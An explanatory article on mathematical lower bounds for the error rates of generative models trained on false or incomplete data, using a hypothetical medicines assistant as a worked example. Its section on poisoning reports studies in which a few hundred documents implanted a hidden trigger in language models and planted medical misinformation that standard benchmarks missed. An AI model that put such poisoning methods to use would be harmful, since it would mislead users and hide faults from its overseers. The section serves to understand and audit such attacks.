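# Lower bounds on the error of generative models trained on imperfect data

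## What a lower bound on a generator's errors says

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new outputs of the same kind, such as text, images, computer code, or answers to questions. Some of these outputs are wrong. When a language model, which produces text, states a plausible falsehood, researchers call it a hallucination. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from limited examples, offers several proofs that such errors cannot fall below a certain rate under stated assumptions. Depending on the proof, the reason may be that the training data contains mistakes, lacks the facts that users ask for, or comes from a different population than the cases the model is used on.

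People easily read too much into these proofs. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved one such lower bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but warned in the introduction that it does not make hallucination inevitable. The warning is consistent with the title because the theorem holds only under certain conditions, which a model can break. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of later work for general readers, also lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception.

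### Terms, and an example to try them on

A hypothetical assistant answers questions about medicines. Its developer trains it on 100 million question-and-answer records. Two million of these (2%) are false, and 20 million (20%) concern a question that no other record answers. Each question has 100 possible answers, one of them correct. These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real product.

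The assistant is a *generator*, a model that learns a probability distribution from examples and samples outputs from it, with or without a prompt. For example, it might have three possible answers to a question about the highest daily dose of some medicine, with probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. It draws one of them each time a user asks.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides all plausible outputs into two classes, *valid outputs* and *errors*, and excludes gibberish. For a medicines question, the errors are the 99 wrong answers. The valid outputs are the correct answer and "I don't know", which is valid because it asserts nothing false. A long answer with a single falsehood counts as an error. The classes don't measure harm, so a slightly wrong dose and a dose ten times too high count the same.

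A generator's *error rate* is the probability that its output is an error, averaged over the questions it receives. If it receives two questions equally often, and gets the first wrong 1% of the time and the second 5% of the time, its error rate is 3%.

*Residual error*, written η, is the share of the training data that is still false or corrupted after cleaning. If 50 of 1,000 records are false and a checker removes 30 of the false ones, 20 of the remaining 970 are false, so η is about 2.1%. For the medicines assistant, η is 2%.

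The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose the training data give the three answers about the dose 98%, 1% and 1%, and the assistant gives them 95%, 4% and 1%. The largest difference is 3 percentage points, for example on the event that the second answer comes out. Kalai and Vempala list an equivalent formula that is often easier to use, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each answer, here (3 + 3 + 0)/2 = 3.

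*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error rate with a given confidence. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, studied learners that must pick a generator from a fixed list of candidates using error-free training data. They showed that for every such learner there is some case in which, after 125 examples, it has at least a one in four chance of picking a generator with an error rate above 0.1%.

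A *lower bound* is a value that the error rate cannot fall below while the stated assumptions hold. If a proof shows that the assistant's error rate is at least 1.5%, then 1.5% is a lower bound. So are 1% and, trivially, zero. The important things are the highest value that someone can prove and the assumptions the proof needs.

### The copying bound

The simplest bound needs only these definitions. Write E for the set of errors. The residual error η is the probability that the training distribution, the source from which the records come, gives to E. (With 100 million independent records, the share of false ones in the data matches this probability to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.) The error rate is the probability that the generator gives to E, provided that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. Total variation distance is the largest gap between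 the two distributions on any event, and E is an event, so the gap on E cannot be larger:

η − error rate ≤ total variation distance

Rearranging gives the bound:

error rate ≥ η − total variation distance

A generator that copies its training distribution perfectly is at distance zero from it, so if 2% of the data are false, it errs 2% of the time. With the same data, a generator at a distance of half a percentage point errs at least 1.5% of the time. At a distance of 2 points, the lower bound is zero and no longer rules out any error rate. No proof can improve the bound without a further assumption, because a generator can reach it exactly. A generator that moves 2 points of probability from the false answers to the true ones, and leaves everything else unchanged, never errs and still matches its data very closely.

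The distance is hard to determine because it is the largest gap between the model and the data over every possible event. A developer who could measure the gap for the one event that matters, "the output is an error", would already know the error rate. The bound is more useful for identifying claims that cannot both be true. If 2% of the data are false, a vendor's model cannot both reproduce the data to within 1 percentage point and never make an error.

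*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) models training data as the work of several sources, each equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question. A model that perfectly fits such data reproduces the average of its sources, which the paper proves never does better than the best source. For example, if three reference works have error rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, a model that copies them has an error rate of 2%.

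The usual training objective is optimized when the model's distribution equals that of the data, so training pushes a model towards copying its data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested small language models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A pure copier would put half of its probability on the correct solution. When the mistakes were random, the 86-million-parameter model put 59.0% there, and the three smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions. When the mistakes followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four sizes, which Krestnikov says was below half because the wrong solutions were shorter. With one false rule of a different construction, training did somewhat favour the correct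 solutions, for reasons he could not establish. This is a single-author preprint on toy problems, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models. Still, these models stayed close enough to copying, especially when the mistakes were consistent, for the bound to be worth taking seriously.

### Two generators that escape it

It is tempting to shorten the copying bound to "false data make a model err". Two generators show that this does not follow.

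The first generator answers every question with "I don't know", so its error rate is zero whether 2% or 90% of the records are false. The copying bound still holds, but it is uninformative. If no training record contains an abstention, the distance between this generator and its data is the maximum of 100 points, so the bound is minus 98% when 2% of the records are false. Kalai and colleagues use the same model to explain why it is hard to prove that models err. They also describe a more useful version, which looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and abstains on everything else.

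The second generator does answer. Suppose that its data contain five independent statements of each fact, each wrong with probability 10%, and that it gives the answer on which at least three of the five agree, abstaining if there is none. It can go wrong only if three or more statements are wrong:

- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00810
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five wrong: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

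The sum is 0.00856, so the generator is wrong at most 0.86% of the time, although 10% of its data are false. This is an upper limit because the wrong statements must also agree with one another to produce an error. If each wrong statement is picked at random from 99 wrong answers, three of them agree so rarely that the error rate falls to about one in a million.

Trained models can do something like this without anyone programming a vote, if the *temperature* is low. Temperature controls how strongly a generator favours its most probable outputs. At temperature 1 the outputs follow the learned probabilities; near zero only the most likely output appears, which amounts to a majority vote among the sources. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and near temperature zero it played at a rating of around 1500. A model trained on players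 rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the experimenters attributed to less diverse data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same with invented facts, simulating 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts and each made their own mistakes. The trained model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources.

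All of this assumes that the statements are independent. If all five come from one leaflet that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time. Abreu and colleagues concede that non-experts often share misconceptions. Language models do too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Those votes came from trained models rather than training records, but voting fails to correct a shared mistake in either case. For the medicines assistant, voting also can't correct errors in 20 million of the records, because they have no companion records to compare with.

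So a share of false data alone does not imply an error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove their bounds for training data without errors and add that noisy data may be expected to push error rates higher, but they don't treat this formally. A proof would have to exclude cases like the majority-vote generator. To be a theorem, a claim that AI must err needs a condition on the data (for example, that the false records agree with each other or that the true ones are missing), on the generator (that it stays close to its training distribution), or on the duty to answer (that it may not stay silent).

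### "No better than" and "no worse than"

A lower bound of 2% on an assistant's error rate means that the assistant is wrong at least 2% of the time. An assistant that is wrong 40% of the time also satisfies this bound. Someone deciding whether patients may use the assistant needs a safety guarantee, which is an upper bound on the error rate.

Unlike most lower-bound arguments, the copying argument also gives an upper bound, because the total variation distance limits the gap on E in both directions. The error rate is at most η plus that distance. If 2% of the data are errors, an assistant within half a percentage point of the data errs between 1.5% and 2.5% of the time. Rittler and Chaudhuri use the special case in which all the data are valid. A generator within 0.1 percentage points of such data errs at most 0.1% of the time.

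Testing is the more common way to get an upper limit on the error rate. Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, note that the number of outputs a judge must inspect to confirm an error rate is inversely proportional to that rate. If 149 independent answers in a row are valid, testers can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 valid answers in a row. These limits apply only to the mix of questions the testers asked.

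Tests and lower bounds can also be used to check each other. Suppose someone claims the assistant is a perfect copy of its data, which would make its error rate 2%, but testers find only 5 errors in 1,000 answers to questions from the training mix. If the true rate were 2%, so few errors would turn up in fewer than one test in 10,000. The bound's arithmetic is correct, so either the assistant is not a perfect copy or the testers marked wrong answers as right.

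### What to settle before trusting a bound

Anyone who states or judges a lower bound for a real generator needs to answer these questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. How did the false records arise? Scattered slips, shared misconceptions and deliberate tampering call for different noise models, that is, assumptions about where the corrupted examples come from.
2. How well could anyone tell valid answers from errors with the same data? Difficulty in judging carries over to producing if the generator is calibrated, which means roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.
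3. How many of the questions concern facts that the data contain once or never?
4. Would more data bring the error rate down, or do the same errors remain however much arrives?
5. Do users ask what the training data cover, and did other models write part of those data?
6. Which assumption of the bound could the developer give up, and what would users lose by it?
7. How much harm does an error do, and how often does it reach someone it can hurt?

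## Find out how the training data are wrong

Two datasets with the same residual error of 2% can impose very different limits on a model's accuracy. If the false records are random mistakes, a learner can correct for them given more records of the same kind, and its error rate can fall towards zero. If they all come from one leaflet that contradicts another on the same questions, a learner can't tell which leaflet is right from any amount of such data. A developer therefore has to choose a noise model before estimating the limit, and should examine the data to choose it.

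### From random slips to a hostile editor

The mildest model is *random label noise*, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988 for yes-or-no tasks. Each answer in the training data flips with probability η, independently of the question and the other flips. This noise sets no lower bound on the error rate, but a learner needs about 1/(1−2η)² times as many examples as it would with clean data. True answers make up a share 1−η of the records and false ones a share η, so true answers lead by 1−2η. Chance fluctuations in a share shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the lead quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it. At η = 2% the factor is 1/0.96², or 1.09. At η = 40% it is 1/0.2² = 25, and at 50% it is infinite, because the recorded answers then carry no information about the true ones.

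Random slips do less harm when a question has many possible answers, because the false records are spread over more wrong answers. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, calculate that such data stay informative until the false share reaches (n−1)/n, where n is the number of possible answers. The medicines assistant chooses among 100 answers, so its limit is 99%. Even if 90% of its records were false, each wrong answer would appear in about 0.9% of the records on a question and the correct one in 10%. By their formula, slips at a rate of 2% destroy about 14% of the information in a yes-or-no answer, but only 4% in a choice among 100. Until more data arrive, this does not help with the 20 million questions that have a single record, where evenly spread slips would make 400,000 of the records false.

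Real mistakes are seldom this tidy, because people share misconceptions and some people tamper with data. Theorists cover such cases with an *adversary*, an imaginary opponent who knows the truth and places the errors where they do the most damage. This approach applies even when nobody has tampered with the data, since a guarantee against the worst pattern of errors also covers accidental ones. Three versions are standard, and they differ in what the adversary is allowed to do.

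Under *agnostic noise*, the adversary can change the answers in the training data but not the questions. The adversary must choose the rule for changing answers in advance, and the rule can give wrong answers in at most a fraction η of cases. A common misconception about one class of medicines is an example.

In *malicious noise*, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985 and Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed, the adversary gets control of each record with probability η and can then write all of it, including the question. Someone who can post to a site from which the developer collects data is in roughly this position.

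*Nasty noise*, from Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz (2002), is the harshest of these noise models. The adversary sees the whole clean data set, chooses about a fraction η of the records, and rewrites them as he likes. He can therefore remove the evidence on a particular question, as a dishonest employee with access to the database could.

### Two worlds with the same data

The lower bounds for all three adversaries use the same argument. If two different truths can produce the same corrupted data, no learner can tell them apart, so every learner must do badly on at least one. For the medicines assistant, the steps are as follows.

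1. Take a set of questions that account for 4% of the records, and also for 4% of what users ask. On each of them, half of the records give answer A and half give answer B. All other records are true.
2. In world 1, A is correct on every contested question. The B records are false, and they make up 2% of the data.
3. In world 2, B is correct. Now the A records are false, again 2% of the data.
4. The records are identical in both worlds, so any training method yields the same generator in both.
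5. Let p be the probability that this generator answers A to a contested question, and suppose that it otherwise answers B. It errs on (1−p) × 4% of all questions in world 1 and on p × 4% in world 2.
6. These two error rates add up to 4% whatever p is, so one of them is at least 2%.

A generator that chooses between the two answers with equal probability has an error rate of exactly 2% in either world. One that always answers A has an error rate of 0% in world 1 and 4% in world 2. Giving a third answer is worse because it is wrong in both worlds.

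The conclusion is about what a developer can guarantee. A developer who happens to choose the right leaflet has no errors, but he could not have known from the data that it was right. The argument also assumes that the generator must answer. It doesn't apply to a generator that says "I don't know" to the contested questions, or to a developer who looks up the answers somewhere else.

Low temperature lets a model correct scattered errors by giving the most common answer, but it doesn't help here. A model that copies its data at temperature 1 answers A half of the time, which achieves the best possible guarantee, an error of 2%. Near temperature zero, the same model gives whichever answer is slightly more common in the records, and it may be wrong on the full 4%.

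The developer can randomize without giving different users different answers by tossing a coin once for each contested question and fixing the result. If there are thousands of such questions, about half of the tosses come out right, and the error rate is close to 2%. This fails when one very frequent question accounts for all of the contested weight. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that such "heavy" points are the only reason predictors that never randomize do worse than those that do.

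### How low the error can go under each adversary

Blanc's paper determines the lowest error that a learner can guarantee under each kind of adversary. His results concern classification, in which a predictor assigns one of two labels to each input. A *deterministic* predictor always gives the same label to the same input, whereas a *randomized* one may give different labels. The table lists the optimal errors, which hold however large the data set is, and their values at η = 2%.

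| Noise model | Deterministic predictor | At η = 2% | Randomized predictor | At η = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 2η | 4% | η | 2% |
| Malicious | η/(1−η) | 2.04% | half of η/(1−η) | 1.02% |
| Nasty | 2η | 4% | 3η/2 | 3% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | 4% | η | 2% |

Malicious noise permits lower errors than agnostic noise because the malicious adversary, though he can write whatever he wants, can't choose which true records disappear. To turn a question into a coin toss, he has to match every true record on it with a false one. With 2 million of the 100 million records, he can match 2 million true ones, which are 2.04% of the 98 million that remain. Under agnostic noise, every change replaces a true record with a false one, so 2 million changes are enough to turn questions with a total of 4 million records into coin tosses.

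A nasty adversary can do both and can also distort how common each question appears to be. A learner that knows the real mix of inputs can detect the distortion, which lowers the best randomized error from 3% to 2%. Blanc shows that a large enough uncorrupted sample of inputs without labels is enough, so the learner doesn't need a full description of the mix. For the assistant, a trustworthy log of people's questions might be enough, even without answers.

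It also helps to know which adversary corrupted the data. Blanc proves that no single learning method is optimal for both malicious and agnostic noise, even with unlimited data. One of his methods is optimal for malicious noise and guarantees an error of at most 3η/2 against the other two adversaries. If η is 2%, a developer who used this method because he could not identify the noise would have a guarantee of 3% under agnostic noise instead of 2%.

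The lower bound from the two-worlds argument still holds when the predictor is a generator, because the argument needs only two of the 100 possible answers. Each result also includes a guarantee that some method achieves the optimum. That guarantee may not hold for generators, because Blanc's methods are for tasks with two labels. His setting also doesn't allow abstention.

All the errors in the table are measured against the truth. If a tester instead scores answers against held-out records from the same corrupted source, a flawless assistant will appear to be wrong 2% of the time.

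### Contaminated distributions

A generator learns a whole distribution, so the question is how close it can get to the true one. Statisticians usually study this with Peter Huber's contamination model, in which the data come from a mixture (1−η)P + ηQ, where P is the true distribution and Q can be any distribution. This is close to malicious noise, except that the adversary fixes Q in advance.

The two-worlds argument works here too. Two truths P₁ and P₂ produce the same data if contaminations Q₁ and Q₂ exist such that

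(1−η)P₁ + ηQ₁ = (1−η)P₂ + ηQ₂

Rearranging gives (1−η)(P₁ − P₂) = η(Q₂ − Q₁). Q₁ and Q₂ can be at most 1 apart in total variation, so P₁ and P₂ can be at most η/(1−η) apart. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives the same threshold for true distributions that nobody can distinguish. Any generator's distances to P₁ and P₂ add up to at least the distance between P₁ and P₂. When that distance is η/(1−η), the generator is at least η/(2(1−η)) from one of them, so no learner can guarantee a smaller total variation error. At η = 2%, this limit is 1.02%.

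Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan (2020), in *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination*, compare two possible true distributions. With a contamination rate η of 2%, the true outputs in world 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.98, and the contamination fills the gap from 0.98 to 1. In world 2, the true outputs are spread evenly between 0.02 and 1, and the contamination fills the gap from 0 to 0.02. In both worlds, the learner sees numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. From this, Schreuder and colleagues prove that every generator has an expected error of at least a tenth of the contamination rate in some world, if the data set is large enough. Their constant is smaller than one half because they cap the share of corrupted records in every data set, whereas Huber's model leaves it to chance, and because the theorem also covers small random noise in the correct records.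 For distributions over a finite list of outcomes, Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, show that part of the unavoidable error is proportional to the contamination rate and remains even as the ordinary sampling error shrinks to zero.

Copying the training data exactly gives an error not far above the limit. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that the contaminated distribution lies within η of the true one. With η = 2%, a generator that reproduces its data exactly is therefore off by at most 2%, while no generator can guarantee an error below 1.02%.

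The 1.02% refers to total variation distance, which counts every departure from the true distribution, including a wrong mix of valid outputs, so it should not be read as an error rate. Suppose Q contains only true records, but far too many of them are about aspirin. A generator that copies the data will produce only correct outputs, but too many of them will be about aspirin.

The example with numbers shows that a generator can differ from the true distribution without making errors, even when the contamination is false. A generator that produces only numbers between 0.02 and 0.98 is never wrong in either world. Its distance from the truth is 2.04% because it leaves out some valid outputs. This distance leads to errors only if the generator must produce an output that is valid in one world but not the other. A user can force that by asking a contested question, but the distribution alone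 does not.

### What trained generators do with corrupted data

These theorems describe optimal learners, and real training methods are not optimal, so experiments are needed to show how well these methods perform. Peng and Jin trained several kinds of model from scratch on data with random errors. At the highest setting, they added as many wrong items as correct ones. They lengthened the training to keep the amount of correct data constant.

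One of the models Peng and Jin trained was GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. When they replaced half of the tokens it had to predict with random ones, its average negative log-likelihood on clean text, which is higher when the model gives the text lower probability, rose from 2.87 to 3.59. Peng and Jin describe this as remarkable resilience, but a simple calculation makes it look less impressive. A model that copied these data perfectly would give every correct token half of its former probability, which would raise the measure by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The actual rise was 0.72. The figures fit a model that has learned the noise along with the language, and that would produce a random token about half of the time at temperature 1, although it would still rank the correct tokens first.

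They also trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, after mislabeling some of the pictures. The generators were diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. Each model was asked for images of particular classes, and a separate classifier judged whether each image matched the request. The table compares the results with the score a perfect copier would get (the clean score multiplied by the share of correct labels) and with the results of classifiers trained on equally noisy labels.

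| Share of wrong labels | Image generator, CIFAR-10 | Perfect copier | Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Classifier, ImageNet-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 73.8% |
| 9% | 84.2% | 85.5% | 95.1% | 73.5% |
| 23% | 69.9% | 72.4% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| 33% | 57.9% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 47.0% | 85.4% | 74.8% |

The image generators did slightly worse than copying, while the classifiers were robust to much of the noise. On ImageNet-1000, with 1.28 million training images, the classifier lost no accuracy, although the longer training may have helped it. Peng and Jin attribute the difference to how much information the input provides, since a label is much easier to infer from a picture than a picture is from a label. Another possible explanation is that a classifier outputs only its most probable label, which works like a vote, whereas the image generator draws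 a sample. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. Copying doesn't fully explain the generators' errors either, because on CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, their score fell from 65.2% to 17.0%, far below the 32.6% that a copier would get.

Krestnikov's experiments with mathematical problems show the difference between ranking and sampling more directly. In one series, half of the solutions were wrong, and he varied the number of false rules that had produced them. With one false rule, his smallest model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one in 47% of pairs. With five, it did so in 86%. But when he added up the probability of all the wrong solutions that the false rules could give, the correct solution's share was only 42%. When errors are scattered, the correct answer can be more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all of them combined.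 A test that compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer will therefore overstate how often the model generates the correct one.

Random errors largely cancel during training because they pull the model's parameters in unrelated directions. Peng and Jin found that the pulls from correct examples were fairly well aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction. The pulls from corrupted examples had an average similarity of 0.001. Errors that follow a common pattern should pull in similar directions, as correct examples do, which would explain why consistent false rules did so well in Krestnikov's tests.

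### Poison in small doses

Deliberate falsehoods are the extreme case of concentrated errors. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in the Pile, a collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of these fields with false text from GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered data gave more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

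When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. TechSpot gives no figure for an unpoisoned model, so one can't tell how much of the 7% the poison caused. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a more useful comparison from the paper, in which replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles on vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

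The reliability of an answer depends on the share of false records among those that bear on it, so a low average over the whole data set can be misleading. In the assistant's data, a dose of 0.001% is 1,000 false records. Spread over all the questions, they would hardly matter. But if they all target one question that has 1,000 true records, the assistant is as likely to answer it wrongly as correctly.

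This also suggests why some attacks need so few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The clean text never contained the trigger, so it included no examples of normal text following the trigger, which is probably why it did not dilute the poison. Without the trigger the models behaved normally, so an attack like this barely changes the average error rate.

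False facts without a trigger seem harder to instill, because they conflict with what the model learns elsewhere. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief in them was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and only 32% with 500. Since this was further training of a finished model, the results may not hold for falsehoods that are present from the start.

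Asking a model about the fact itself may also miss part of the damage. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) examined models trained on false claims from Facebook. After a truthful correction, a model could recover the right factual answer and still make poor decisions on the topic, even where a model that hadn't trained on the claims decided competently after the same correction.

### How to audit a sample

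To find out which noise model fits, an auditor needs a random sample of the data and a trusted reference, such as the approved product information for each medicine. Checking 2,000 of the assistant's records would turn up about 40 false ones. The count would fall between 28 and 52 in 95% of such samples, so the auditor can estimate that η is between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%.

This sample doesn't yet show the pattern of the errors, because 2,000 records out of 100 million will rarely include two on the same question. The next step is to search the full data set for each false record's companions, the other records that answer the same question. Suppose the auditor checks ten companions for each. If the errors are scattered slips, about 8 of the 40 false records will have no companions, since a fifth of all records have none. Only about 6 of the 320 companions of the other 32 will be false. If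 the errors are concentrated on contested questions, as in the two-worlds example, all 40 will have companions, and about 200 of those 400 companions will be false, so the two cases are easy to tell apart without careful statistics.

| Companions of the false records | Likely cause | Best guarantee at η = 2% if the generator must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all true | Random slips | Approaches zero as records accumulate |
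| Half true, half giving one wrong answer | Two sources in conflict | 2% with randomizing, up to 4% without |
| Nearly all false, with the same wrong answer | Shared misconception or one copied source | 2% |
| None | Unknown | Depends on what further records show |

The row with unanimous errors deserves the most attention. A program can list every question on which the records disagree, but when all the records on a question repeat the same mistake, only a check against the outside reference will find it.

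If errors are random, two false records on the same question will agree only once in 99 times. Frequent agreement suggests a common origin, and the auditor should then count errors by source, date and medicine. The auditor can also compare the mix of questions in the training data with a trustworthy log of what users ask. This can show whether someone has added or removed records on particular subjects, which distinguishes malicious and nasty noise from noise that only changes answers.

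The auditor makes mistakes too. Wrongly marking 1% of the true records as false would add about 20 false alarms to the 40 real errors in the sample. The companions of those 20 records will be true, so the errors will look more scattered than they are. A second person should recheck every record marked as false before anyone studies the pattern of errors.

Random sampling is unlikely to find a small, targeted attack. If 250 of the assistant's 100 million records are poisoned, a sample of 2,000 has a 0.5% chance of containing any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 1.2 million records. The auditor can do better by tracing who supplied the records and searching the entire data set for unusual phrases that recur in one supplier's records.

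## Turn a limit on judging answers into a limit on producing them

A model trained on data with no false records can still err, because the records may not settle every question that users ask. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for this case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026). The theorem numbers below follow this article and differ from those in the preprint it grew out of, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

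The proof uses the generator to judge answers. Any generator gives each possible answer a probability, and the proof sorts answers into likely and unlikely ones by these probabilities. If the data contain too little information to tell valid answers from errors, some of these judgments will be wrong. The theorem converts these mistakes into a minimum error rate for the generator.

### A test for judges

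In the *is-it-valid problem*, a judge sees an output and decides whether it is valid or an error. Kalai and colleagues score judges on a fixed test. Half of the items come from the training distribution, which for now contains no false records, so all of them are valid. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from all possible errors. A judge that accepts everything is wrong on half of the test.

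A generator can be turned into a judge that accepts an output if the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the generator produced only errors, all equally often. A medicines question has 99 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/99, or about 1.01%. If the assistant gives three answers to a question about a dose probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, its judge accepts the first two and rejects the third.

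### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 holds for any generator:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the generator's judge gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid outputs. The *calibration gap* δ is the difference between the probability that an output lies above the threshold under the generator and the same probability under its training distribution.

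The proof splits the outputs at the threshold. Let a be the share of all possible errors that lie above the threshold, where the judge wrongly accepts them. Let b be the probability that a training record lies at or below the threshold, where the judge wrongly rejects it. Errors and training records each make up half of the test, so a + b is twice the misclassification rate.

The generator gives each of the a × |E| errors above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, so their total probability is at least a.

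The training distribution gives outputs below the threshold a total probability of b. The generator's total for these outputs differs from b by at most δ, because a surplus on one side of the threshold means an equal deficit on the other, so it is at least b − δ. At most |V| of these outputs are valid, and the generator gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid outputs account for at most |V|/|E| of its total. The generator therefore produces errors with probability at least b − δ − |V|/|E|.

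Adding the two sides gives a + b − |V|/|E| − δ, as the theorem claims.

Theorem 2 extends this to generators that answer questions. The proof is the same but weights each question by how often users ask it. |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers for any question, and |E| becomes the smallest number of errors for any question. A medicines question has two valid answers, counting "I don't know", and 99 errors, so the correction |V|/|E| is 2/99, or 2.02%.

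Suppose all of the assistant's records are true, and it has learned the answers to 90% of the questions but nothing about the other 10%. The table compares three ways of handling the unknown questions. In each case the training distribution gives the correct answer and never abstains.

| On the unknown 10% | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 100 answers the same probability | 5% | 0 | 7.98% | 9.9% |
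| Always says "I don't know" | 5% | 10 points | None | 0% |
| Picks one answer per question and always gives it | 5% | 9.9 points | None | 9.9% |

The first assistant gives each answer 1%, just below the threshold, so its judge rejects the correct answer along with the wrong ones. The bound is about 2 percentage points below the actual error rate because the proof allows 2.02% for valid answers below the threshold, but these get only 0.1%.

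The other two assistants have a large calibration gap, so the theorem no longer guarantees that they make errors. The second makes none, but the third errs as often as the first, and with full confidence. Giving up calibration lets a model avoid errors only if it does something sensible instead, such as abstaining.

The factor of 2 can't be made much larger. As Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint, a judge that has learned nothing is wrong about half of the time, and a generator's error rate can't exceed 100%.

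The misclassification rate in the theorem is that of the judge built from this particular generator. To get a bound before the model exists, one must show that every generator trained on such data would yield a judge with a high misclassification rate.

### Why training keeps the calibration gap small

Developers usually start by training a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining minimizes *cross-entropy*, the average over the records of −log of the probability the model gives each one. Kalai and colleagues show with a short calculation why minimizing cross-entropy pushes δ towards zero.

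Take a trained model and multiply the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold by a factor s. Then rescale everything so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Write P for the training distribution's probability above the threshold and G for the generator's. The cross-entropy changes by

−P × ln(s) + ln(s × G + 1 − G)

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is G − P, whose size is δ. If δ isn't zero, some small change in s lowers the cross-entropy, so the model was not at a minimum. For example, if the model gives 70% to outputs above the threshold and the data give them 60%, setting s to about 0.64 closes the gap and lowers the cross-entropy by 0.023.

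This pressure is weak when the gap is small. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates differences in log-probability to total variation distance, closing a gap of δ lowers the average log loss per output by at least 2δ². That guarantees a reduction of 0.02 for a gap of 10 percentage points, but only 0.0002 for a gap of 1 point. Training could easily stop before it removes the last point or two, which matters when the whole bound is only a few points.

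The argument also requires a model flexible enough to make such an adjustment. It applies to the whole training distribution, but training uses only a finite sample. A model that memorizes its training records and outputs them at random fits the sample very well, but its gap is large on new records from the same source because it gives many of them almost no probability.

An auditor can measure δ without knowing which answers are true. She compares the share of records that lie above the threshold with the share of answers sampled from the model that do. The model must not have trained on these records, or memorization will hide the gap. With 10,000 of each, and shares of 90.0% and 90.6%, the difference is 0.6 points with a margin of error of about 0.8, so the gap may well be zero. She does need to know |E|, which is easy when each question has 100 possible answers but hard for essays, because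 nobody knows how many plausible false essays there are.

A small δ is easy to achieve. A generator that gives every output the same probability has a gap of zero, since no output lies above its threshold. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala described the condition as a weak form of accuracy. Stricter measures of calibration compare predictions with frequencies at every threshold, much like checking whether it rains on 30% of the days when a forecaster gave a 30% chance.

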